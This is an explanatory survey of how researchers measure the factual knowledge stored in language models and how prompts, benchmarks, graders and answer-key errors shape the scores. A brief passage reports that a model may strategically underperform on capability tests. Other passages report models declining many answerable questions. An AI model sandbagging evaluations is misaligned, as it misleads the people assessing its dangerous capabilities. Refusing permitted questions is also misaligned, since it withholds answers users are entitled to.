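# Measuring how much factual knowledge language models store, and how the result depends on the way they are asked

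## What it means for a language model to know a fact

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state many facts from their training text without looking anything up. Researchers call the knowledge a model stores from training its parametric knowledge, as opposed to facts that a user puts in the prompt or that the model finds by searching. They have tried to measure the amount of this knowledge since at least 2019. The results depend heavily on how they ask, partly because "know" has no settled meaning for a language model.

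### Basic terms

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "Boardwalk" might enter the model as "Board" and "walk". Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer it picks one token on the basis of those probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. If *q* is the question and the answer *a* consists of the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, then

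P(*a* | *q*) = P(*a*₁ | *q*) × P(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it.

These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A model often has many billions of them. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each round of predictions, the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Nobody enters facts individually, but text such as Wikipedia contains many assertions about the world, and a model that trains on enough of it can pick up some of them, as *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) points out.

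Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term more broadly, to include letting a model use more computing power while it generates its output. The extra computing power often goes to thinking, the text a model writes before its final answer.

A test is closed-book when the model answers without documents, search or other tools. Such tests usually ask about facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), an example from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). Public databases such as Wikidata store facts in this form, which makes it easy to turn them into thousands of test questions. Many facts do not fit this form neatly, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*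 (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the subject and object, letting the relation between them be as complicated as it is in the source text.

### Five tests of one fact

One of their examples is that the rock band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, in August 1991. The subject is Oasis, the object is the Boardwalk, and the relation is "played its first show at". There are at least five ways to test whether a model knows this, and they can give different results.

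The first test gives the model an unfinished sentence instead of a question, such as "In August 1991 Oasis played its first show at the", and checks whether the model continues with "Boardwalk". This is called a fill-in-the-blank probe, or cloze probe. Petroni and colleagues used it to define knowledge: a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. Calderon and colleagues go further and supply the whole passage that led up to the object in the original source. They reason that this recreates the context in which the model saw the fact during training, so if any prompt can bring the fact out, this one should. Success is evidence that the model has encoded the fact, meaning that its weights hold the fact whether or not ordinary questions bring it out. This is a low bar, because a model might reproduce a memorized sentence without using the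 fact anywhere else. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model could also continue with "bottom of the bill", which is true of that night but doesn't name the venue.

Most benchmarks use direct questions, such as "Where did Oasis play its first show?" Here knowing a fact means recalling it, or producing the stored answer without being shown it. This test comes closest to what a chatbot user experiences, but it relies heavily on a single output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to be cautious about that. The output can change with the phrasing of the question or the rule for picking tokens, and a rule that looks only one token ahead can miss the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

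An example with invented numbers shows how always choosing the most likely next token can miss the most likely answer. Suppose the model gives "Manchester" a probability of 0.5 as the first token and "Board" 0.4. After "Manchester", the probability splits among three venues in the city, "Academy" (0.4), "Apollo" (0.3) and "Arena" (0.3). After "Board", the token "walk" is almost certain. The model therefore produces "Manchester Academy", whose total probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the tester never sees the right answer, "Boardwalk", which has a probability of about 0.4.

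A stricter standard requires the right answer under every rewording. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but names Hamburg when the same fact is worded in a different order. Calderon and colleagues would say this model doesn't know the capital. They require correct answers across phrasings and also in the reverse direction, where the tester names the club and asks for the band. Models that learn a fact in one order often fail to produce it in the other, a weakness that researchers call the reversal curse. The reversed question is also awkward to write, because more than one band may have made its debut at the Boardwalk. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* specifies a "famous band" to narrow the possible answers.

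A stricter definition of knowledge would also require the model to know related facts. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. They trace this idea to the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who holds that every belief belongs to a system of beliefs that have to fit together. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) turns a similar idea into a measurement by classing a correct answer as "brittle belief" if the model's answers to neighbouring questions do not cohere with it. In the Oasis example, the model might also have to place the first show in Manchester and not date the club's opening to 1995.

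Multiple choice requires much less of the model. The tester asks the same question but offers the Boardwalk, the Haçienda, the International and King Tut's Wah Wah Hut as answers, so the model only has to recognize the right one. It may manage this even if it has stored the fact too weakly to recall it unaided. But it may also guess correctly without having stored the fact at all. A random guess is right one time in four, and a model that has stored only that Oasis came from Manchester can rule out King Tut's, which is in Glasgow, and raise its chance to one in three.

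The remaining test examines how the model scores possible answers rather than what it writes. Gekhman and colleagues collect plausible right and wrong answers to a question and use the model to compute a score for each. They measure knowledge as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. If the question is where Oasis first played, and the Boardwalk outscores three out of four wrong clubs, the result is 0.75. Only a result of 1 counts as full knowledge. The scores may come from the token probabilities, which an outsider can observe in the output, or from the model's internal states, the intermediate numbers it computes between reading the question and producing those probabilities. To get scores from the internal states, the researchers train a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct. When the internal scores do better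 than any score from the output, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge. By this definition, a model can know an answer even if it never generates it.

Suppose a model completes the sentence, gives the Boardwalk in reply to "where", picks the right option from four, and internally scores the Boardwalk above every other club, but answers the reversed question with the Stone Roses. It knows the fact by every test except the reversed question, so two research groups using different tests could truthfully report opposite results about it. Safavi and Koutra observed something similar across the field in 2021, when they found that different studies set their own standards for what a model should know and so reached different conclusions.

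Philosophers have not settled the matter either. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% denied that language models currently know anything, compared with 31% of the computer scientists, and the two groups favoured somewhat different definitions of knowledge. It seems more useful to ask what a given test is for. The second and third tests matter to someone who wants to rely on a chatbot's answers, but finding out what the weights contain, and what a more skilful user might get out of them, also requires the more generous tests.

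### From training text to graded answer

A correct closed-book answer normally results from a chain of five events: the training text contained the fact, training left it in the weights, the question brought it out, the model stated it instead of withholding it, and the grader marked the answer as correct. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain from training data through internal states and token probabilities to the output, but presents it as a way to organise the analysis, not as a proven causal path.

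A model can fail to produce a fact for any of three reasons. The fact may be missing from its training text, as it must be if the event happened after training ended. For example, Oasis entered the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame in 2026, so a model that finished training in 2025 cannot have read about it. The model may also have seen the fact in training but not stored it in a usable form, perhaps because it appeared only once, on an obscure web page. Finally, the model may have stored the fact but fail to recall it when asked a particular question.

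The fourth link concerns behaviour more than memory. Post-training teaches models to decline some questions and admit uncertainty in others, so a cautious model may reply that it is not sure where Oasis first played even though the Boardwalk was its most probable answer. Many scoring schemes give this refusal the same zero as a wrong answer. More troublingly, a model may strategically underperform on tests of its capabilities. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) counts this possibility among the limits of capability evaluations.

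Whether a reply counts as correct also depends on the grader. A program that searches for the string "Boardwalk" would reject "a club on Little Peter Street in Manchester", which describes the right building without naming it. The same program would accept "the Boardwalk in Sheffield", which names a real venue in the wrong city. A third reply, "a club in Manchester", is true but less specific than the question intended.

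Small losses add up along the chain. If 90% of the facts that reach each link get through it, the final score after five links is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The weights in this hypothetical model hold 81% of the facts, so a reader who took the score as a measure of how much the model stores would underestimate it by more than a quarter. The score also would not show at which links the facts were lost.

A benchmark can also overstate what a model knows, because a correct answer does not need the whole chain. A lucky guess skips the first three links, and so does an educated guess. For example, a model that has stored only that Oasis began as a small Manchester band might name a well-known small Manchester club and be right. A benchmark gives a correct guess full marks, but most of the philosophical accounts that Fierro and colleagues review do not count it as knowledge. Sartwell holds that a guess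 is not a belief at all, and Robert Nozick, as they present him, holds that it lacks justification.

Ye and colleagues argue that we cannot tell from a model's outputs alone whether it never had a fact or failed to retrieve it, or whether a right answer reflects understanding or coincidence. They sort answers by whether they are right and whether the training text contained the material, which gives four categories instead of the usual two. This separates wrong answers on material the model saw in training from wrong answers on material it did not, and it makes right answers on unseen material suspect. The method requires searching the training text, which most developers do not publish. Ye and colleagues used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public.

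### Why the distinction matters

A developer who wants better answers needs to know which link failed, because the remedy depends on it. According to Calderon and colleagues, if the model never encoded the fact, the remedy is to change pretraining by using a larger model or training text that covers more ground. If the model holds the fact but cannot produce it, better post-training, a different prompt, or room to think before answering is more promising. A developer who mistakes the second problem for the first may pay for a larger model that stores more facts but still fails on many of the same questions. If the fifth link failed, only the grader needs to be improved.

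The stakes are higher in safety testing, where underestimating a model's knowledge is more dangerous than overestimating it. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it has dangerous capabilities, some of which consist largely of knowledge, for instance about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If a model scores poorly because of poor recall or a habit of refusing, the knowledge is still in its weights, and another prompt or some further training might bring it out. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound. The evaluation measures only what the developer's elicitation method drew out of the model, where elicitation covers everything done to get an answer, from the wording of the prompt to additional training. Outsiders with more computing power or better ideas may draw out more. Petroni and colleagues made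 the same point about harmless facts in 2019. For some relations, a different sentence template produced more correct answers, so their scores were only a lower bound on what the models knew.

Rules for developers have begun to reflect this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice for AI requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match what potential misusers could do. The evaluation group METR (2025) includes a similar requirement in its template for company safety frameworks, with the stated aim of not underestimating models. It is doubtful that anyone can fully meet such a requirement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability,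 and calls for research on efficient ways to detect rare or suppressed abilities.

A report of a score should at least describe how the testers obtained it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do, if it doesn't explain how testers elicited the behavior, is really a claim about one testing configuration. The same holds for a claim about what a model knows. "The model does not know where Oasis first played" may mean only that the model did not produce the word "Boardwalk" when asked one question, once, in one wording.

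## Choosing the facts and the form of the question

No test can cover every fact, so a test's score is an estimate for the population of facts from which its questions were sampled. A model that can name every national capital but hardly any village mayors would score close to 100% on a test of capitals and close to 0% on a test of mayors. Each score would be correct for its own kind of fact, but neither would measure how much the model knows overall.

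### Which facts to ask about

Some researchers choose facts about both famous and obscure subjects so that they can measure how accuracy changes with popularity instead of relying on one average. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of questions about subject-relation-object facts chosen this way. In 2024, Kai Sun and colleagues published Head-to-Tail, which sorts its questions into popular, middling and obscure groups.

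The mix of popular and obscure subjects can change a score even if the model's answers stay the same. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to list what it knew about 600 Wikipedia subjects, 200 in each of three popularity groups. The model produced 34% of the facts in their reference material for each of the obscure and middle groups, and 47% for the popular group. A plain average is 38%, but popular subjects make up only 5% of the collection the researchers drew from, so weighting each group by its real size gives 35%.

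Other tests use questions chosen to be difficult. OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, when the best models were already close to the maximum score on older sets such as TriviaQA. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), it contains 4,326 short questions on subjects from geography to television, and GPT-4o and Claude both got fewer than half of them right. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that human workers wrote the questions and that the selection favoured ones that were difficult for GPT-4.

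When a benchmark keeps only questions that models get wrong, its scores depend on how strict the filter was. FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of Google's FACTS suite, was built this way. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, began with questions that many users had shown interest in, favoured the least common topics among them, and required Wikipedia to support each answer. They then kept only the questions that five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, all got wrong. After human checks, 2,104 questions remained. Any of the five models would therefore score close to zero on this set, however much it knows.

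Such filters may also disadvantage particular models. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. They removed repetitive questions (119 concerned the founding of Colombian municipalities) and 809 whose source websites restrict the use of their content for AI. Among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Finally, they dropped questions that all the leading models got right. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original and Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 points lower, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. The filter seems to have most disadvantaged the models it used and some related models, though Haas and colleagues did not test that explanation.

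Exam questions are another source of facts to test. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, consists of multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic and professional subjects. Many of them require reasoning as well as knowledge. A physics question might require the model to recall a formula and then do a calculation. A wrong answer could come from either step, and a model that reasons well may derive an answer it never stored. The set has also become too easy to separate the best models, which score above 90%. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has dropped a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, from its overall index and added its own knowledge test.

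### Recent scores on short-answer tests

That test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, covers six areas of economic value, including law, health and software engineering. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, at 67%. GPT-6 Astra led by 44 to 43 on a separate index that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Refusals therefore explain only a small part of what it missed. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, so newer scores may not be comparable.

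Gemini 3 Pro led FACTS Parametric in December 2025 with 76.4%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (63.2%), Grok 4 (58.6%) and GPT-5 (55.8%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers for this test and also grades it, which might favour Google's models. Cheng and colleagues had three people check each answer, and they report that a panel of judges from three companies produced the same ranking.

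In the SimpleQA Verified results that Haas and colleagues published in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with 55.3% of questions right, ahead of OpenAI's o3 (51.6%) and GPT-5 (50.9%). With search and other tools, models came close to a perfect score, which confirms that the answers are easy enough to find. Epoch AI retired its own scores for this test in August 2026 because models differed so much in how readily they guessed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Epoch AI now tells models that a wrong guess carries no penalty, and the models it retested declined under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%.

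### Errors in the answer key

A model can also lose points because the answer key is wrong or incomplete. Shared names are a common cause. One SimpleQA question asks for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán "born in 1988", presumably including the year because the name alone would fit several people. Without such a detail, a question can have more than one right answer when the key lists only one.

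Sources also disagree about dates and numbers. One model gave the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 as 8,333, but the SimpleQA key gave 8,282. Another model gave the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as 2,111,532, which was 46 fewer than the key. The grader marked this answer wrong because the original rules required a match to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues now accept a range around such figures, usually 1% for medium-sized numbers and 5% for very large ones.

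A range does not help when two sources give different accounts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* introduces a test of 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which human reviewers confirmed two conflicting accounts. The best of 32 models gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for nearly all the others. On an ordinary test with a single accepted answer, a model that gives only one account gets the point only if it happens to have learned the one in the answer key.

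Other answers were once correct but are now outdated. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) cites an analysis in which Xunyi Jiang and colleagues found outdated answers for 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive questions in popular test sets. An outdated answer key gives credit for the old value and marks the current one wrong. The usual remedy is to put a date in the question, which FACTS requires for any fact that can change. But one of its published examples asks for a boxer's win-loss record without a date, so another fight would make the answer key wrong.

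These errors are most common among obscure facts. Thousands of sources state the capital of Germany, so a mistake in one of them would stand out. The founding date of a small town may appear on only two websites, one copied from the other, and the person writing the question is unlikely to notice an error. Obscure people are also harder to tell apart from others with the same name, because sources give fewer details about them.

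Selecting for difficulty raises the share of questions with wrong keys, because a model that gives the true answer to such a question appears to have failed. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys and that a model answers 80% of the other 970 correctly. A filter that keeps only the questions the model "failed" retains 194 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 13%. Human checks after the filter, like those for FACTS, are therefore more valuable than checks before it.

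If a fraction *e* of the answer keys is wrong, a model that knows every answer scores only 1 − *e*, unless it shares the errors. This cap matters most near the top of the scale. With 5% of the keys wrong, a model that scores 94% makes almost no real mistakes, while most of the failures of a model that scores 50% are still real.

The cleaning of SimpleQA shows roughly how large the effect is. At one stage, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because of ambiguity or conflicting sources, and corrected some answers. These changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 56.5, and accepting ranges for numerical answers raised it to 58.4. The final removal of easy questions lowered it to 55.6, close to its 55.1 on the original SimpleQA, so comparing only those two scores would miss the 4.4-point rise from the corrections.

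### Short answers, options and lists

Among question formats that don't reveal the answer, short-answer questions are the easiest to grade. Cheng and colleagues allow only questions about a single fact with one correct answer, and they exclude yes-or-no questions because a model could guess. Short-answer tests don't measure knowledge that doesn't fit into a few words. OpenAI's paper on SimpleQA leaves open whether models that do better on short answers also make fewer mistakes in long ones.

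Multiple choice is even easier to grade, but it tests only recognition and rewards lucky guesses. MMLU-Pro makes lucky guesses less likely by offering ten options instead of MMLU's four.

List questions require more than either form, because the model has to find every item that qualifies and then stop. ListQA, which Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran released in October 2026, contains 9,045 questions whose answers have three to ten items. A simple one asks which songs that Bruno Mars both performed and choreographed were nominated for a choreography award between 2010 and 2024. Harder questions also ask for details of each item, such as who won and with what result. People wrote all the questions from Wikipedia tables, and an audit of 481 found errors in eight (1.7%), so errors in the answer key cannot explain much of a low score.

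To grade a list, the software pairs each item in the model's answer with the most similar item in the key, and a second language model judges whether the two match. Precision is the share of the model's items that are right, and coverage is the share of the key's items that appear in the model's answer. (Researchers usually call coverage "recall", which is easy to confuse with recalling a stored fact.) The F1 score combines precision *P* and coverage *C* as 2*PC* / (*P* + *C*), and it is low if either is low.

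Without thinking, the best model, GPT-5.4, reached an F1 score of 36.5 out of 100, with 44.5 on the simple lists and 24.9 on those with details. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 35.0, and most models stayed below 20. Thinking improved the factual scores of every model the researchers tried it on, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 50 on the harder lists, by a small margin.

A low score could mean that the models lack the facts or that they cannot assemble a list. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked by giving nine models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Scores rose by 34 to 65 points:

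| Model | From memory | With the source page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 |

For the larger models, then, most of the difficulty is in answering from memory. The experiment cannot separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but failed to recall. It does show that the form of the question itself lowers scores. Opus 4.6 lost 15 points even when given the answers, so 85 is a more realistic ceiling for its memory score than 100. For Ministral, a small model, the ceiling was about 38, so its score of 3.3 partly reflects trouble with reading tables and building lists.

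About 78% of the questions centre on the United States, and the models did best on content from North and South America and worst on content from Africa and Asia. Questions spread more evenly across regions would probably have produced lower scores. The answer key for each list comes from a single table, so a model's precision score falls when it names a valid item missing from that table.

### Asking for everything

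Giordano and Razniewski argue that all these tests can detect only knowledge that somebody thought to ask about. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) make the same criticism in *LLMpedia*. Both papers call the problem availability bias, after the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described how people judge by the examples that come to mind. A model could store a great deal of knowledge about Indonesian railway stations, for example, that never affects its score. The proposed alternative is to let the model decide what to state, then check its statements.

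Giordano and Razniewski's test, BeQu (short for "Beyond Questions"), uses a fixed set of 10,000 subjects but no fixed questions. The subjects are a random sample of Wikipedia articles, excluding very short articles and ambiguous titles. Giordano and Razniewski prompt the model to list everything it knows about a subject, such as Martin Luther King, as subject-relation-object facts. They suggest 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and perhaps five or ten for obscure ones, and they tell the model to return an empty list if it does not know the subject.

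The researchers collect the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents on each subject, and another model extracts reference facts from them. To measure precision, a judge model compares each of the tested model's statements with the ten most relevant passages from these documents. To measure coverage, the judge checks whether the tested model's list contains or implies each reference fact.

In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski ran 20 models on 500 of the subjects. No model did well on both precision and coverage of the reference facts. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score, 0.378 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a precision of 67% and a coverage of 26%. GPT-5 Nano was the most precise model (83%) but covered only 9% of the facts. Gemini 3 Flash covered the most (35%), with a precision of 39%.

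The precision figures understate the models' accuracy, because a statement counts against the model if the passages neither support nor contradict it. Only 5% of GPT-5.4's statements contradicted the passages, while 28% were neither supported nor contradicted. In one case, a model placed a college in Rajarhat, which is part of Kolkata, but the judge could not confirm this because the passages mentioned only Kolkata.

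Coverage depends just as much on the reference material. In a check on 100 subjects, 20 web documents contained about 41% of the information in 200 documents, so a larger collection would have given the models a different and much longer list to reproduce. Scores also depend on the judge. An earlier edition, BeQu's *Beyond questions* (2026), used a different judge and 200 subjects, and its F1 scores ranged from 0.171 to 0.473, compared with 0.086 to 0.378 in the autumn edition. The ranking of models within one edition is more informative than the absolute scores.

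LLMpedia also lets the model choose the subjects. Saeed and Razniewski had three models write encyclopedias from memory. Together the models wrote about 1.3 million articles, including a million by GPT-5 mini. Each model began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and marked terms in it for articles of their own. Software removed duplicates and generic terms, and the model wrote about the rest, marking more terms in each new article.

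To check the result, another model extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article and compared them with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. Wikipedia had articles on 567 of the subjects in a random sample of 1,000 GPT-5 mini articles. For those subjects, it supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%, while the remaining 30.5% were unverifiable. For subjects not on Wikipedia, the researchers searched 133 selected websites. Where these sites had usable material, they supported 57.6% of the claims.

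Saeed and Razniewski attribute the unverifiable share to a limit of the evaluation, which they say cannot confirm some of what the model knows. They point out that this share grew from 4% to 43% as the articles moved away from the starting point, while the share of contradicted claims stayed at 2% or less. This is plausible but not conclusive. An invented detail about an obscure village would also count as unverifiable rather than contradicted, because no source would cover it. The data are compatible with any true accuracy between 68% and about 99%. A follow-up, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), describes the model's main failure as silence, not error, but the model did make these claims, and the reference works did not cover them.

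GPT-5 mini has taken most of the tests in this section, though not always with the same settings:

| Test | Task | Result for GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose among given options | About 90% correct |
| LLMpedia | Write articles on subjects of its own choice | 68% of claims supported |
| BeQu | List everything about a given subject | 61% of statements supported, 19% of reference facts covered |
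| SimpleQA Verified | Give a short answer | 17% correct, 60% declined |
| FACTS Parametric | Give a short answer | 16% correct, 68% declined |

Saeed and Razniewski take the gap between the first two rows as evidence that exams overstate how reliable a model is. But the bottom rows show that fixed questions can also produce a far lower figure than free writing. A model that chooses its own topics can keep to facts it has stored, and leaving other facts out does not lower its accuracy figure in LLMpedia.

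The figure also depends on how many articles the model writes. In a pilot in which GPT-5 mini wrote 5,000 articles with the same settings, Wikipedia supported 89.5% of its claims. In a sample from the first 120,000 articles of the main run, the share was 78.6%, and across all one million articles it was 68.4%. As the model used up familiar subjects, it had to write about more obscure ones, so a researcher could raise its score by ending the run early.

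Comparisons between models have the same problem, because each model's own output determines which subjects it is tested on. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias when each had 120,000 articles. On those shared subjects, Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims by Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open-weight model. In a sample from Llama's own encyclopedia, the share was 64.5%.

BeQu largely avoids this by giving every model the same subjects and by measuring coverage, but its results still depend on how much each model returns. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects with little thinking and for 15 with a lot of thinking. As thinking increased, its coverage rose from 17% to 31% and its precision fell from 71% to 54%. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, at least twice as many as in any other category, and the researchers suspect that it is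 deliberately cautious about individuals. A prompt that restricted GPT-5.4 to a fixed list of relations raised its precision from 55% to 77% but halved its coverage.

Willingness to answer can also lead a model to make claims about things that don't exist. The researchers tested this with 100 made-up subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 stated facts about 22 of them, and Llama 4 Scout did so for 91.

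A comparison within OpenAI's GPT family suggests how much such habits can affect the result. In a smaller BeQu experiment, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.232, GPT-5.1 scored 0.453 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.284, with most of the differences due to coverage. On the short questions of FACTS Parametric, however, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-5.1, with 55.8% against 43.2%. It is more likely that GPT-5 leaves out facts it could recall if asked directly than that GPT-5.1 had learned twice as much as GPT-5 and also forgotten a good part of it. Saeed and Razniewski suggest combining free writing with targeted questions on the same subjects, which would show how much of what a model omits it could have recalled.

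## Fill-in-the-blank probes

In 2019 Petroni and colleagues released LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), the first widely used test of factual knowledge in language models, to find out whether a model could serve as a database of facts. It was far narrower than BeQu or LLMpedia. The models of that time could not follow instructions, so the researchers used fill-in-the-blank probes instead of questions.

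The strongest model in the study was BERT, released by Google in 2018 and trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. BERT is a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides of each gap. Causal language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, use only the text before the token they predict.

### How LAMA works

LAMA takes its facts from four sources. Google-RE supplies 5,527 facts about where and when people were born and where they died. T-REx, the largest source, supplies 34,039 facts from Wikidata in 41 relations, such as "capital of" and "native language". ConceptNet supplies 11,458 everyday facts, for example that ravens can fly. The last 305 come from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions that the researchers rewrote as statements with a blank, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of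 relativity was developed by ____."

For Google-RE and T-REx, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation, such as "X was born in Y". A program replaces X with the subject and leaves Y, the object, blank. ConceptNet includes sentences that people wrote, so the program only hides the object.

The missing object always had to be a single token. With longer answers, the researchers would have had to decide how many tokens to generate and how to compare short answers with long ones, and each decision would have affected the scores. They also restricted the candidates to about 21,000 tokens that all the models shared, because the right token is harder to pick out of a larger set, and one model had a vocabulary of about 800,000 tokens while BERT had about 30,000.

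The model gives each of the 21,000 candidates a probability, and the program ranks them. If a subject has several correct objects, as a country with several neighbours does, the program removes the other correct objects from the ranking before scoring each one. The score, called precision at one, is the percentage of facts for which the correct object ranks first. An object in second place counts as a miss, although it may also be a sign of knowledge. For T-REx, the researchers calculate the score for each of the 41 relations and average the results, so a relation with 225 facts counts as much as one with 996.

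They compared the models with a baseline that gives the same answer for every subject, namely the most common one for the relation:

| Source | Facts | Always the most common answer | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 22.0 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | not applicable | 17.4 |

BERT-large's accuracy varied widely between relations. On Google-RE, it got 16.1% of birthplaces right but only 1.4% of birth dates. On T-REx, it reached 74.5% for capitals, where each subject has its own object, but 34.2% for relations in which many subjects share an object and 24.3% for relations in which a subject can have several. The four non-BERT models in the study all scored below the constant-answer baseline of 22.0% on T-REx.

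BERT's scores impressed people in 2019 because they compared well with those of a conventional program that reads sentences and extracts facts into a database. Petroni and colleagues gave that program sentences that stated the facts and helped it match up the names, but it scored only 33.8 on T-REx and 7.6 on Google-RE. On the SQuAD questions, however, a system that could search Wikipedia scored 37.5, more than twice BERT-large's score.

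Some of BERT-large's mistakes had little to do with knowledge. It completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs" where the answer key had "dog", and gave the Australian politician Gordon Scholes's party as "Labour" instead of "Labor". For "Time is", the answer key had "finite" and the model's top prediction was "short".

### The search for better templates

Several groups tried to raise the lower bound that Petroni and colleagues reported. They all used Wikidata facts that were not in the test to look for better templates.

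In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and object of a known fact, and turned the words linking them into templates. They also paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. They then kept the template that gave the most correct answers on additional facts. Small changes in wording made a large difference. For footballers, replacing "plays in Y position" with "plays at Y position" raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. For religion, replacing "X is affiliated with the Y religion" with "X who converted to Y" raised it by 60 points.

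Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used software to write the template, which consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank. The software repeatedly picks a trigger token, uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would most increase the probability of the right answers, tries the most promising ones and keeps the best. The results are rarely English; for example, the template for a player's position contains "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive".

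Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a template consist of tokens at all. A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in BERT-base), before it does anything else. Their method, OptiPrompt, leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts a few such vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₘ directly. For each relation, it minimises

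L = −(1/|D|) × Σ log P(*o* | *s*, *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ)

where the sum runs over the pairs of subject *s* and object *o* in a training set D of 800 facts. The lower L is, the more probable the right objects are on average.

Zhong and colleagues compared the methods on the same T-REx facts with the same model, BERT-base:

| Method | Template for country of citizenship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten (LAMA) | X is (blank) citizen | 31.1 |
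| Best paraphrase (Jiang and colleagues) | X is a citizen of (blank) | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | X … badminton pieces internationally representing (blank) | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | X (vector) (blank) (vector) | 48.6 |

Jiang and colleagues raised the score to 39.6 with a weighted combination of templates. When they counted a fact as known if any of their templates produced it, the score was 52.6.

The model's weights did not change, so none of this improvement comes from a better model. If BERT-base holds the 48.6% of facts that OptiPrompt retrieved, a researcher using only the handwritten templates would have missed more than a third of them. But this assumes that the search for a template adds no facts of its own.

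### What a template can learn by itself

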